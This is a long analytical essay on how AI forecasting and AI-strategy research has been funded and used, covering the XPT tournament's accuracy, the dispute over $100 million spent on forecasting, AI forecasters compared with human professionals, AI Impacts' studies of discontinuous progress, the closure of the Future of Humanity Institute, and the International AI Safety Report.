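One question was how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* reports median answers of $35 million from superforecasters and $60 million from experts. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in 2022. So GPT-4's training cost probably exceeded the superforecasters' figure for 2024 in the same year that they gave it.

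They made similar errors about what AI would be able to do. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results on AI.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
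| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts were both too optimistic about clean energy, so the superforecasters weren't simply cautious about all technology. For example, the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

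Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. But the typical individual forecaster did worse than two simple rules: assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy considerably, though there was no good evidence that even the median beat extending the trend. A client should therefore try extending the trend in past data before paying for forecasts.

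The tournament couldn't show whose forecasts about extinction to trust. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median expert put it at 3%. Participants who were more accurate on the near-term questions were no more likely to hold one view than the other.

### The call for better benchmarks

Of the four cases, this tournament has the best-documented link to a funding decision. Cotra ran Open Philanthropy's call for harder tests of AI agents, which was published in November 2023 and cited the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive says Open Philanthropy told the institute that the tournament had played a part in the idea for the call.

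Its participants expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, so those tests would soon stop distinguishing between models. It also found that progress on the tests wasn't a crux in disagreements about the dangers of AI. People who disagreed about the dangers could agree about AI's future MATH score, and learning the score wouldn't bring their views closer together.

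Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked instead for tests of how close AI agents were to doing consequential work in the real world. It thought hardly any existing benchmarks tried to measure the difficult, open-ended tasks found in most professions. *Open Phil releases RFPs for LLM Benchmarks and Forecasting*, a summary of the call, explains that if agents did badly on these tests, an expert who feared an imminent catastrophe should become less worried for the time being. In the companion call, Open Philanthropy named the tournament as a model for future projects and asked especially for conditional forecasts.

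The forecasts' errors did little harm here. Participants underestimated the speed of progress, and accurate forecasts would have strengthened the case for harder tests. The tournament was also only one influence on the call, since Cotra had her own reason for wanting early warning about agents.

Even a clear influence on a grant doesn't prove that the grant did good. One award under the call gave Princeton University $1,045,620 to develop a test of AI agents in software engineering. *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* objects that at least two awards went to professors who were building agents, and so were advancing the abilities that worried the funder. A hard test can alert the public to dangerous abilities, but it also gives developers a goal to work towards.

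### Did $100 million buy anything?

In 2026 a forecaster who had ranked first on the prediction market Manifold for about a year argued that funders in the effective altruism movement should stop paying for forecasting. He had also made tens of thousands of dollars on another market, so he had something to lose if people stopped valuing forecasting skill. He estimated that the movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, with no visible benefit.

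He compared this with the results of other causes that the same donors support: hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, about 200,000 lives saved from malaria, and laws on AI that have passed or nearly passed. He knew of no comparable case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision. He thought it had been reasonable to try forecasting in the hope of a very large benefit, but that a funder that makes such bets also has to stop funding the ones that fail.

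He thought forecasting survived because it had become part of the movement's culture. In his view, it is fun, it lets people be right when others are wrong, and it feels productive. Someone can spend an evening moving a prediction market on AI from 57% to 53% and believe they have improved the world's understanding. He also thought that forecasters, like cryptocurrency enthusiasts, had started with a tool and then looked for problems to solve with it.

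He also argued that if forecasts were really useful, most of the money would go to teams answering important questions, not to websites and software. Open Philanthropy's awards to Metaculus mostly paid for software. It lists $11.25 million in three grants for developing the platform, and $632,400 in two awards for tournaments. The platform grants didn't buy answers to any particular question, but that doesn't prove they were wasted, because a platform can serve many clients.

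In a long reply, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute agreed with many of the criticisms. He said that the effect of forecasting had been far smaller than he had hoped, and he was disappointed by how often experts and superforecasters underestimated AI. He hoped that the institute's monthly expert panel would soon identify reliably better forecasters.

But he said much of the benefit was secret. He said the institute had informed AI companies' policies on when more capable models need stronger safeguards, and had advised officials, but couldn't share most of the details. It had also done commissioned research for Coefficient Giving's grantmaking. His main public example was the call for benchmarks. He thought the fair comparison was with groups such as Epoch AI and GovAI, whose work also has effects that are spread out and hard to measure.

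He also distinguished the institute's work from betting markets, which the critic estimates trade about $500 billion a year, much of it on sport and short-term prices. It is hard to estimate a policy's effects from market prices, because people may adopt the policy for reasons that also affect the outcome. Traders have little reason to bet on events that are distant or very unlikely, and they make more money if they keep their reasoning to themselves, while a client usually wants the reasoning as much as the forecast itself.

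Several readers weren't satisfied with the reply. One said it was nearly empty without its AI examples, so forecasting should have to compete for money with other work on AI safety. The chief executive largely agreed. Another thought AI companies' safety policies were poor or ignored, so informing them was no achievement. A third worried that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk might have made the policies worse. The chief executive answered that the institute's work on these policies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which experts and superforecasters tended to agree.

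Secret evidence is a harder problem. The institute shows its confidential examples to its funders and lets them judge the benefit. The funders are better informed than anyone else, but they chose to fund the institute and may not want to find that they were wrong. Outsiders can't tell whether a company changed its policy because of a forecast or cited the forecast to support a policy it had already chosen.

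An economist in the discussion suggested that forecasting groups pool their private cases and estimate what share of each client's spending the forecasts affected and how large the effect was. She offered to describe her own cases privately to an outside observer. If forecasts inform a tenth of a funder's $1 billion yearly budget and make that tenth 20% more effective, the gain is worth $20 million a year and would repay $100 million in five years. If they inform only a hundredth of the budget, repaying it would take fifty years. An observer who saw the records could at least tell which share was closer to the truth.

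The public evidence supports the critic's claim that the $100 million spent on forecasting has led to very few identifiable decisions. His stronger claim, that forecasting hasn't proved useful, goes further than the evidence, because the benchmarks call is a counterexample and he can't see the private cases. It is still up to the organisations seeking funding to show that forecasting is useful.

### The Forecasting Fund closes

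Coefficient Giving had already decided to stop treating forecasting as a separate cause. It told applicants in February 2026 that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, which became inactive on 30 March. The fund had paid for platforms, software, research on methods, tournaments and efforts to get decision-makers to use forecasts. Coefficient Giving doesn't explain the closure on the fund's page, but says it still makes important forecasting grants through other funds, such as the one for transformative AI. Forecasting projects in that fund have to compete with other AI work, as the reader had proposed.

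The fund's last call was for AI systems that make forecasts or help people reason well. Coefficient Giving originally planned to spend $8–10 million on it, with most grants between $100,000 and $1 million, but later cut the number of projects it expected to support.

The call addressed the complaint that forecasts don't help anyone decide. It gave the example of a candidate whose chance of winning an election rises from 45% to 60%. The election may matter a great deal, but knowing about the change wouldn't help most people decide what to do. A forecast of emissions with and without a particular carbon tax would be more useful. The call also favoured applicants who could show that decision-makers wanted what they planned to build, and invited tools that break a vague worry into questions with checkable answers.

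### AI forecasters

According to the call, AI might match superforecasters before 2030. It seems to have come close within months. Forecasts have also become cheap enough to order for decisions that previously didn't justify the expense.

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. The system read 212 sources and put the probability at 7%, taking five minutes and costing $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Hiring a team of people to study such a question could take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. At $8, even a fund considering a $50,000 grant can afford a forecast and repeat it every week.

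Agreement between the three doesn't show that they are right, and nobody has tested AI forecasters much on distant or very unusual events. Alexander also asked the two systems about a US-China treaty to slow AI development, with technical checks on data centres, and they gave it chances of 1% and 2.2%. He belongs to a movement that is spending a lot of money to achieve such a treaty, and he decided the question was probably outside what the systems were good at. He admitted that this looked bad, since he had just predicted that other people would ignore AI forecasts they disliked.

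There is more evidence about forecasts of nearer events. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. ForecastBench is the institute's ongoing test of AI forecasters. Half of its questions are generated from data such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

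Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024. The institute must estimate how they would have done on later questions, and it accepts that the estimate becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. The institute planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026.

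On market questions, ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price, which they could copy. *The copier line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it. So matching superforecasters on these questions doesn't prove that an AI system can do as well on a client's private question, where there is no price to copy.

Metaculus avoids both problems by having people and bots forecast the same new questions at the same time, and by hiding the people's answers. In its early 2026 tournament, ten Pro Forecasters and a team of the best bots answered the same 99 questions. To avoid rewarding luck, Metaculus picked the bots by their results on other questions. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

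| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 |

On a yes-or-no question, the bots would score about −20 if they gave the actual outcome a 57% chance and the Pros gave it 70%. They would score about −1.25 if they gave it 69%. The latest gap could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, they often won by more. The bots scored higher than the Pros on questions with numerical answers and lower on the others, though there were too few of each kind to be sure the difference is real.

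The Pros' advantage is clearer when they compete as individuals, since nine of the ten scored higher than every bot. Against the Pro team, the best single bot scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Much larger teams did worse because they included weak bots. A client who wants forecasts close to the Pros' standard should therefore buy from a few of the best systems and pool the answers, which would still cost far less than hiring people.

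## AI Impacts, universities and independent scholars

An AI system can now forecast a clearly defined event for $8, but someone has to define the event first. This is hard for a question such as whether AI progress will suddenly jump, because a forecast can't be scored until someone decides what to measure, what the usual pace is and how big a change counts as a jump. AI Impacts, university researchers and independent scholars have done this slow work for years. They have different funders and answer to different people, which affects the kind of work they produce.

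### From AI to the cotton gin

Paul Christiano and Katja Grace founded AI Impacts in 2014, according to EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)*. It grew partly out of their attempts to write down arguments, such as the case for thinking AI is dangerous, as nested lists. They put the main claim at the top and its supporting claims underneath, so a reader who rejected the conclusion could work down to the exact point of disagreement. The lists were annoying to read, Grace told Filan in the 2021 interview *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, so AI Impacts gave each claim its own web page, with a conclusion at the top and the evidence below.

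One set of questions begins with whether AI will leap ahead at around human level. Some people expect this because they think important technologies often leap ahead, and a researcher can check that claim without knowing much about AI. The cotton gin, which separates cotton fibres from their seeds, looked like a promising example. Popular accounts say Eli Whitney's 1793 version made American cotton so profitable that it revived the demand for slave labour.

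AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* (2020) collects claims about how many pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day. It measures a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. By this measure, Whitney's gin was probably 10 to 25 years ahead of its time.

The number of years of progress that an improved version of Whitney's cotton gin represents depends heavily on the previous growth rate. Output per person seems to have been growing by about 4% a year, so the gin's roughly 2.5-fold improvement equals 23 years of progress. Before 1747, growth had been only about 0.05% a year, and at that rate the same improvement would equal about 1,800 years. Most of the evidence on when growth sped up consists of second-hand or third-hand claims from the 1700s.

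The researchers also found reasons to doubt the popular story. Some planters kept using foot-powered gins for at least sixty years after Whitney's invention, and American cotton production grew about as fast just before the invention as just after.

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reported on 37 trends of this kind and found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. Six of these events show how varied the ten were.

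| Event | What changed |
|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, 2650 BC | The tallest structure went from about 13 metres to 62.5 |
| Paris Gun, First World War | The highest altitude a man-made object had reached went from about 1 mile to 25 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Passengers could cross about four times as fast as on the fastest liner |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | A short message took hours instead of more than a week |
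| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosives went from about twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about 4,500 times |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | A weapon could travel between Moscow and New York in 24 minutes instead of 14 hours |

Some of these jumps came from steady progress that nobody could use at first. Planes had been getting faster for years before 1919, but they couldn't break the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly that far. Grace thinks someone who tracked rocket speeds could have predicted the jump in missiles. AI might follow the same pattern if it improves steadily but is little use for a job until it can do the whole job.

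Even the clear cases involve judgment. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship size had been growing at a steady rate, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if growth had been speeding up, as it was for warships of the time.

These figures can't give the probability that AI will jump, because AI Impacts looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped. It also offered outsiders $50 to $500 for good examples, according to the magazine Discover. Jumps are therefore probably rarer in technology as a whole than in this collection. Even in the collection, *Discontinuous progress investigation* by AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in 18 of the 38 trends. The research is most useful for rebutting claims that jumps never happen or that every famous invention causes one.

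Grace accepted that few people outside AI Impacts could use data on cotton gins. She thought the organization's most useful product for others working on AI risk was a page of arguments for and against a sudden leap, which drew on the historical research. Many of the pages that should have connected the small questions to the large ones didn't exist yet.

### Choosing projects and paying for them

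AI Impacts kept a shared spreadsheet of every project that seemed relevant. In their last serious effort to choose from it before the 2021 interview, staff members first scored each project by how much they liked it, considering how much it would inform other questions and how well equipped they were to do it. They then debated the projects that excited some people and not others. They made the final choice by roughly judging importance and difficulty, though sometimes they had also promised a piece of work to a funder.

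Grace preferred projects that added a new fact. A reader can use a fact about cotton gins without trusting her opinion about AI. The choice of projects also depended on who was available. Her background was in human ecology and philosophy, so AI Impacts did more history and less machine learning than the questions might have required. When Filan asked what work would best complement hers, she suggested similar empirical research by people who knew more about AI.

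AI Impacts' research has been cheap. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) announced two grants totaling $58,010, enough for a part-time researcher for about a year, with a little left for workshops and the website. Open Philanthropy later made six grants totaling about $1.5 million, roughly an eighth of what GovAI spent in 2025 alone. One of these, for $345,000, paid for an expert survey. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given more than $450,000 by July 2022.

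Grace hoped in 2022 to have at least four full-time people again soon, and the 2023 survey paper lists five authors affiliated with AI Impacts. Besides Grace, AI Impacts now lists only two people in support roles and 18 past contributors. The last grant to AI Impacts on Open Philanthropy's list was made in 2023, for $620,000 over two years, so a shortage of money may partly explain the smaller staff.

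Some former staff took roles in which they could act on their views. Asya Bergal became a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund in September 2020 (Long-Term Future Fund, *September 2020*, 2020) and was its chair by the following spring. The fund expected to spend $3–8 million in 2021 (Long-Term Future Fund, *May 2021*, 2021). Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped run an AI Impacts workshop on writing short stories about possible futures, later led the *AI 2027* scenario.

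### What Oxford gave the Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute was much larger than AI Impacts and eventually had more money than it could spend. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is a history of the institute by Anders Sandberg, one of its researchers, who warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete.

The institute began as a three-year project, with money from the donor James Martin. Martin's school at Oxford supplied about 60% of the institute's funding until 2016. The insurer Amlin and private donors gave about 20% each.

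Oxford gave the institute standing, which helped it win respect for subjects that people had laughed at. The university also gave it an unusual range of colleagues and students. From 2018 the institute paid for doctoral students in subjects including law, engineering, clinical medicine and zoology. Its researchers also worked with Amlin to study whether insurers were in danger because they all relied on the same few catastrophe models, so that one mistake could hurt the whole industry. They produced a way of scoring that risk in 2015, though Sandberg thinks the project was never a natural fit.

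The university also gave some researchers time. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about threats to humanity's existence, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about the dangers of AI far beyond human ability. A client who had commissioned a report on existential risk probably wouldn't have paid for five years' work on one chapter.

Most of the staff had less freedom than this suggests. In the early years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they had to write papers that other academics would recognise. The European Union paid for their first large project, on the ethics of enhancing human abilities. They produced the required reports and spent the rest of their time on the questions they cared about.

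Later researchers usually had contracts of two or three years, and the institute offered an extension to only about 30% of them. Sandberg defends this because it let the institute take a chance on unusual people at a university where it was nearly impossible to dismiss anyone. But a two-year contract also gives a researcher good reason to avoid questions that would take five years to answer.

### How the university came to close it

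Open Philanthropy gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Together the grants were more than three times what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had given by 2016. The second was the largest donation the philosophy faculty had ever received. A large part of it remained unspent because the faculty could process few new hires and later stopped hiring altogether.

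According to Sandberg, bureaucracy slowly suffocated the institute. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, getting it into the institute's account took as much work as reading and writing 308 emails. Hiring senior people from outside philosophy was nearly impossible, which worked against the mix of subjects the institute existed to provide.

In 2020 the faculty froze hiring and fundraising at the institute, which had recently had about 40 staff. Many of its leading and junior researchers then left and weren't replaced. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it wouldn't renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed in April 2024.

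Sandberg doesn't give the faculty's reasons for the freeze, but he accepts that the institute was partly to blame because it put too little effort into university politics and several times badly misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages. It also kept the informal habits of a small group for too long as it grew. A philosophy faculty might reasonably have worried about a fast-growing group that hired people from other subjects and disliked procedure, although that doesn't explain why four years of conflict ended in closure.

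He thinks the institute was right to work on important subjects before they were fashionable and to stay with them long enough to build a field. He also concludes that long-term money with few restrictions is worth more than a large sum. The unspent grant supports this, though its restrictions came mainly from the university rather than the funder.

One member doubted that anyone could copy the institute by copying its structure, because it depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture. Funders would find this hard to act on, since a culture is much harder to fund than a building.

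### Where its people and questions went

GovAI is the institute's clearest successor. Allan Dafoe came to Oxford in 2017 to set up the institute's AI governance programme, which became its largest team. The team left in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. Ben Garfinkel, who was there at the launch, introduced GovAI's annual report for 2025. By the end of that year, GovAI had about as many staff as the whole institute did at its peak, and people from its training programmes had gone on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute.

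Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, has taken up some of the institute's more speculative questions. The institute had a programme on whether AI systems might be sentient, and another on what a very advanced civilisation could physically achieve. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) sought $3.9 million, partly for research on digital rights and the governance of space. Forethought also planned more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power.

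Forethought had a different problem from the Oxford institute's. It had strong job candidates but thought it might not have enough money to hire as many as it wanted. Its existing funds covered a basic budget only until mid-December 2026. Leaving a university makes hiring easier, but an independent nonprofit has to keep raising money from donors to pay its staff.

Other people from the institute joined organisations that this kind of research is meant to inform. Daniel Dewey, an early safety researcher there, went to Open Philanthropy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its administrator, became the first executive director of a similar centre at Cambridge, while Toby Ord stayed at Oxford. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led a two-year programme for young researchers, used the AI Impacts blog in 2024 to announce the winners of an essay competition, which offered $25,000 in prizes for work on how AI might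 automate wisdom and philosophy.

These moves make it hard to treat the organisations as independent sources of opinion. If two former Oxford colleagues, one now at a foundation and the other at a nonprofit, agree on something, they may both have reached that conclusion years earlier in the same discussions at Oxford.

### Independent scholars

Independent scholars can work on these questions without an employer's permission, and many live on small grants. The Long-Term Future Fund (2020) gave Robert Miles $60,000 to make videos about AI safety and help safety organisations with communication, and gave Alex Turner $30,000 to study when AI designs would seek power. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit that funds research on AI and related subjects, paid one researcher £2,000 in 2024. Manifund, a website on which chosen individuals give out other people's money, lists $13,000 in May 2026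 for a history of ideas about the future.

Other scholars have a job and do the research in their spare time. They can choose awkward subjects because their income doesn't depend on anybody in the field.

A writer who uses the name Larks spent years publishing long annual reviews of organisations working on AI safety, including AI Impacts and the Future of Humanity Institute, starting before 2019. He compared each group's output with its budget, and its savings with its plans for the next year, to help donors judge where money would do the most good and how urgently each group needed it. He likened the role to a securities analyst's. A researcher at one of those organisations would have found it difficult to write that a rival had been poor value, and even harder to write it about a likely future employer.

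His reviews took more than an hour to read, and he eventually stopped writing them. He later recalled that they had taken a huge amount of somewhat painful work, and that he was never sure how many people they helped. The reviews were popular with readers, but so were posts that had taken far less effort. A foundation employee might have learned whether a colleague had used such a review to make a grant.

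Nuño Sempere contributed in a more modest way. He took a project from AI Impacts' public list, looking for technologies that had caused sudden progress, and wrote it up in *Discontinuous Progress*. He also separately compared the *Great Eastern* with passenger and sailing ships, and Grace linked to his charts in her own post. He didn't need a job at AI Impacts because it had published both the question and a way of measuring the answer.

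Independent scholars often have nobody responsible for checking their work. Online readers may find mistakes, but they choose what to read and don't have to finish it. A grant of a few thousand pounds gives a researcher little reason to turn down a permanent job, so projects may end when the author finds one. Officials and AI companies are also unlikely to show confidential material to someone with no institutional affiliation.

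Joining a larger project can solve some of these problems. The 2023 survey paper by Grace and colleagues had nine authors. Two described themselves as independent, two worked at universities in Bonn and Oxford, and five worked at AI Impacts.

### How the arrangements differ

Grace's main complaint about academia is that researchers tend to start with a method they know and then look for questions it can answer. AI Impacts starts with a question and uses the best method it can find, even if that method is bad. Filan, who was working in academia, added that peer reviewers check whether a paper answers its question well but rarely ask how much the answer would improve the world.

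He gave the example of an AI Impacts page on how long mathematicians take to prove conjectures. The page described a dataset and a way of estimating the time, showed a graph and gave the answer. An academic would probably have made it longer and connected it to a series of related papers. Grace thought that a rough calculation was often enough for a discussion, and that the researcher should then move on and return only if someone needed a more precise answer.

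Filan didn't fully accept the contrast. His supervisor, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, thinks a doctorate should answer questions about AI as well as possible. Filan had also just published a quick blog post that received a lot of criticism, which he thought was justified. Grace conceded that she might be unfair, since academics may be trying to ask good questions and answer them well.

AI Impacts hasn't always kept to its own method either. Grace calls long projects a failure, but in 2022 she admitted that investigations usually grew into large groups of pages before any were published. Its large surveys have also been slow.

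In her 2022 essay, Grace described several ways workplaces for this research differ. Four of these differences are the most useful to a funder choosing between workplaces.

| | Public or private | Quick or polished | Generalist or specialist | Neutral or persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Public | Aims for quick, often slow | Generalist | Aims to be neutral |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Mostly public | Papers and books | Specialists in many subjects | Research first, then advocacy |
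| GovAI | Public reports and private advice | Mostly polished | Specialists in AI policy | Gives advice based on its research |
| University departments | Public | Polished | Specialist | Varies by author |
| Independent scholars | Mostly public | Either | Either | Varies by author |

AI Impacts' position on the last of these is now harder to judge. Grace wanted to find out whether AI was dangerous, not how best to convince people that it was. But her host, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has concluded that AI is dangerous. MIRI (2024) described its new focus as telling policymakers and the public about a "dire situation" and trying to mobilise a response.

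AI Impacts might not publish a finding that undermined its host's campaign. Its methods offer some protection, because it publishes its reasoning and in December 2024 it released the code for a new analysis of its 2023 survey. Critics can use the code to check how much the results depend on AI Impacts' choices, but not to find out which projects were never done because nobody on the staff wanted to do them.

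### Will AI suddenly speed up?

Several of these groups have studied whether AI will start to improve much faster, and their answers reflect how they work.

AI Impacts can offer historical evidence about the pace of technological progress. Chess programs took roughly 50 years to go from amateur to superhuman level, which counts against the idea that AI always passes quickly through the range of human ability. Grace also noticed that some of the large jumps in her collection were the beginning of faster growth. After the Pyramid of Djoser, the Egyptians built four more record-breaking pyramids in about a century, the last of them 146.5 metres tall. After a new kind of superconductor broke the temperature record in 1987, others soon broke it again.

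This suggests that people should watch for a change in the rate of progress as well as a single leap. METR found such a change at Anthropic, which was improving its models about twice as fast as in earlier years. But the historical cases are a limited guide to AI, which can help design its successors in a way that pyramids could not.

Academics have often approached AI through the history of other general-purpose technologies. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and oppose treating it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe also used electricity as a guide in a 2021 paper that GovAI listed among its research, and argued that general-purpose technologies have broad but delayed effects on military power. Both pieces are mainly about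 how a technology changes society, which could happen slowly even if the technology itself improved very quickly.

In a later talk to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on? (2026)*, Narayanan defended the idea of normal technology "unless and until" something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern. He still thought that no laboratory result would suddenly put everyone out of work. A funder who finds him persuasive therefore still needs to know how likely such a break is.

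The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo now works, treats that exception as the main case. Its *AI 2027* tells a detailed story about AI speeding up AI research. According to the group's funding request on Manifund, the website had about a million visitors, and the group had run about 35 exercises in which participants acted out the arrival of very advanced AI. A page about cotton gins would probably not reach so many people, but readers can accept a vivid story without checking its assumptions.

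The group's staff have done well at shorter forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of them came 10th, 16th and 41st among 413 people who predicted AI progress in 2025. It names only staff who agreed to be named. The three did particularly well on a hacking test where most people underestimated progress, and each did worst on a test where they had overestimated it. A year of test scores can't show whether the scenario's later, more dramatic events are likely.

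For *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to predict how fast AI would progress and how it would affect society under several hypothetical conditions. Such a survey can show whether people disagree about AI progress or about its effects. For example, two people who both expect AI to automate research might disagree about how much the economy would change, and no test of AI's research skills would settle that disagreement. The samples are too small to represent experts or superforecasters generally, but they are large enough to show which questions need a larger study.

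A funder could have paid for the history, the scenario and the small survey without any AI company's cooperation. METR's measurements at Anthropic required access to the company, which an independent scholar would have had little chance of getting.

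## How analysis reaches governments

Governments can get access that few independent scholars can, but they have less freedom than foundations to act on what they learn. A foundation can make a grant because its director finds an argument convincing, while a minister who restricts a product has to defend the decision to parliament, the courts and the companies that lose money.

An official drafting a rule that would make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA needs sources she can cite, and she needs them before ministers decide. The average of several hundred forecasts on a public website won't persuade a hostile committee, however accurate it is. She may have to keep the draft secret, which makes it hard to ask outsiders about it. She also needs to know how likely an engineered epidemic is and how much the rule would reduce that chance.

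The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute says decision-makers often find this last kind of forecast the most helpful. His institute's study of man-made epidemics comes close to what she needs. But it estimated the combined effect of screening and strong AI model safeguards, so she can't tell how much of the benefit would come from her screening rule alone.

### A report with Finland's foreign ministry

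A government can get outside analysis by asking for a report. The usual example from the Future of Humanity Institute is *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance* (2017). According to Sandberg, the report came out of a workshop that the Global Priorities Project, a joint venture between the institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism, organised with Finland's foreign ministry. The institute took part in the workshop. People often describe the paper as a report for the ministry, but the arrangement Sandberg describes was looser than a commission.

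The report recommended rules for research on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, international exercises to prepare for engineered pandemics, and more diplomatic attention to existential risk. A foreign ministry could act on all three, for example by raising them at the United Nations. The report discussed AI, but none of these recommendations was specifically about it. Sandberg counts the report as practical policy work but doesn't say what the ministry did with it.

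Other work by the institute reached government more visibly. A British minister praised a 2021 report on national resilience that its staff had helped to write, and the prime minister quoted Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* at the UN General Assembly. A speech is weak evidence of influence, because a speechwriter can add a quotation after ministers have settled the policy.

The institute's researchers set up a forecasting project on the COVID-19 pandemic that prepared analysis for officials in several governments, and 10,000 people a day used it. Officials had to decide within days whether to close schools, so even a rough estimate could help if it arrived in time.

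### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report gives officials a review of the evidence on advanced AI that they can cite. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, to lead it after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

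The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition. Bengio, as chair, chose the writers and senior advisers and had the final say on every sentence. Governments nominated an advisory panel, which commented on drafts. If its members couldn't agree, Bengio decided, and those who still objected could have their views recorded in a footnote or appendix. Governments have more power over the UN's climate reports, whose summaries they approve line by line.

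For the 2026 edition, outside specialists read early drafts. The panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups then commented on a combined draft. Many of the people and organisations that work on AI strategy took part.

| Role | Some of those involved |
|---|---|
| Writers | Tom Davidson of Forethought, Sayash Kapoor, and staff of Epoch AI, GovAI and Apollo Research |
| Senior advisers | Arvind Narayanan, Thomas Dietterich, Stuart Russell |
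| Advisory panel | Nominees of 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |
| Organisations that reviewed it | GovAI, RAND, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI |
| Informal reviewers | Allan Dafoe, Ben Garfinkel, Eli Lifland, Anders Sandberg |

The people involved hold a wide range of views. They include Dietterich, who objected to the AI Impacts survey, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who think AI is a normal technology. But some people helped to review a report that relied on their own organisation's work. The 29 countries involved include China but not the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, so American officials may find the report less useful as an authority.

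Its section on what AI may be able to do by 2030 relies heavily on research by small nonprofits. The figures on computing power come largely from Epoch AI, and those on the length of tasks AI can complete come from METR. The Forecasting Research Institute supplied forecasts, including one that AI will use 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030.

One of the forecasts comes from a pilot study, apparently the one that METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran with eight experts and ten superforecasters. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would make six years' worth of progress in two years, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. The superforecasters' figure seems to have risen to 18% when they assumed that AI could outdo human researchers on projects lasting a month. An official who cites these numbers could easily miss that they come from 18 people, because more than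 100 experts helped to produce the document.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, supplied four scenarios for AI in 2030. In the first, progress stalls and AI still needs a lot of human help. In the second, progress slows and AI is a useful assistant. In the third, progress continues and AI can do many professional tasks that take a person a month. In the fourth, progress accelerates and AI matches or surpasses people at mental work. Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible but give no probabilities, so an official can use them to check whether a plan would work in each scenario, but not to decide how much to spend preparing for the fourth.

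A synthesis takes a long time to write, and AI keeps advancing in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues reported that AI could complete half-hour software tasks 80% of the time, and that the length of task it could complete at that rate was doubling about every seven months. On that trend, AI would reach tasks of several hours by 2027. By spring 2026, within months of publication, METR had already estimated a task length of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

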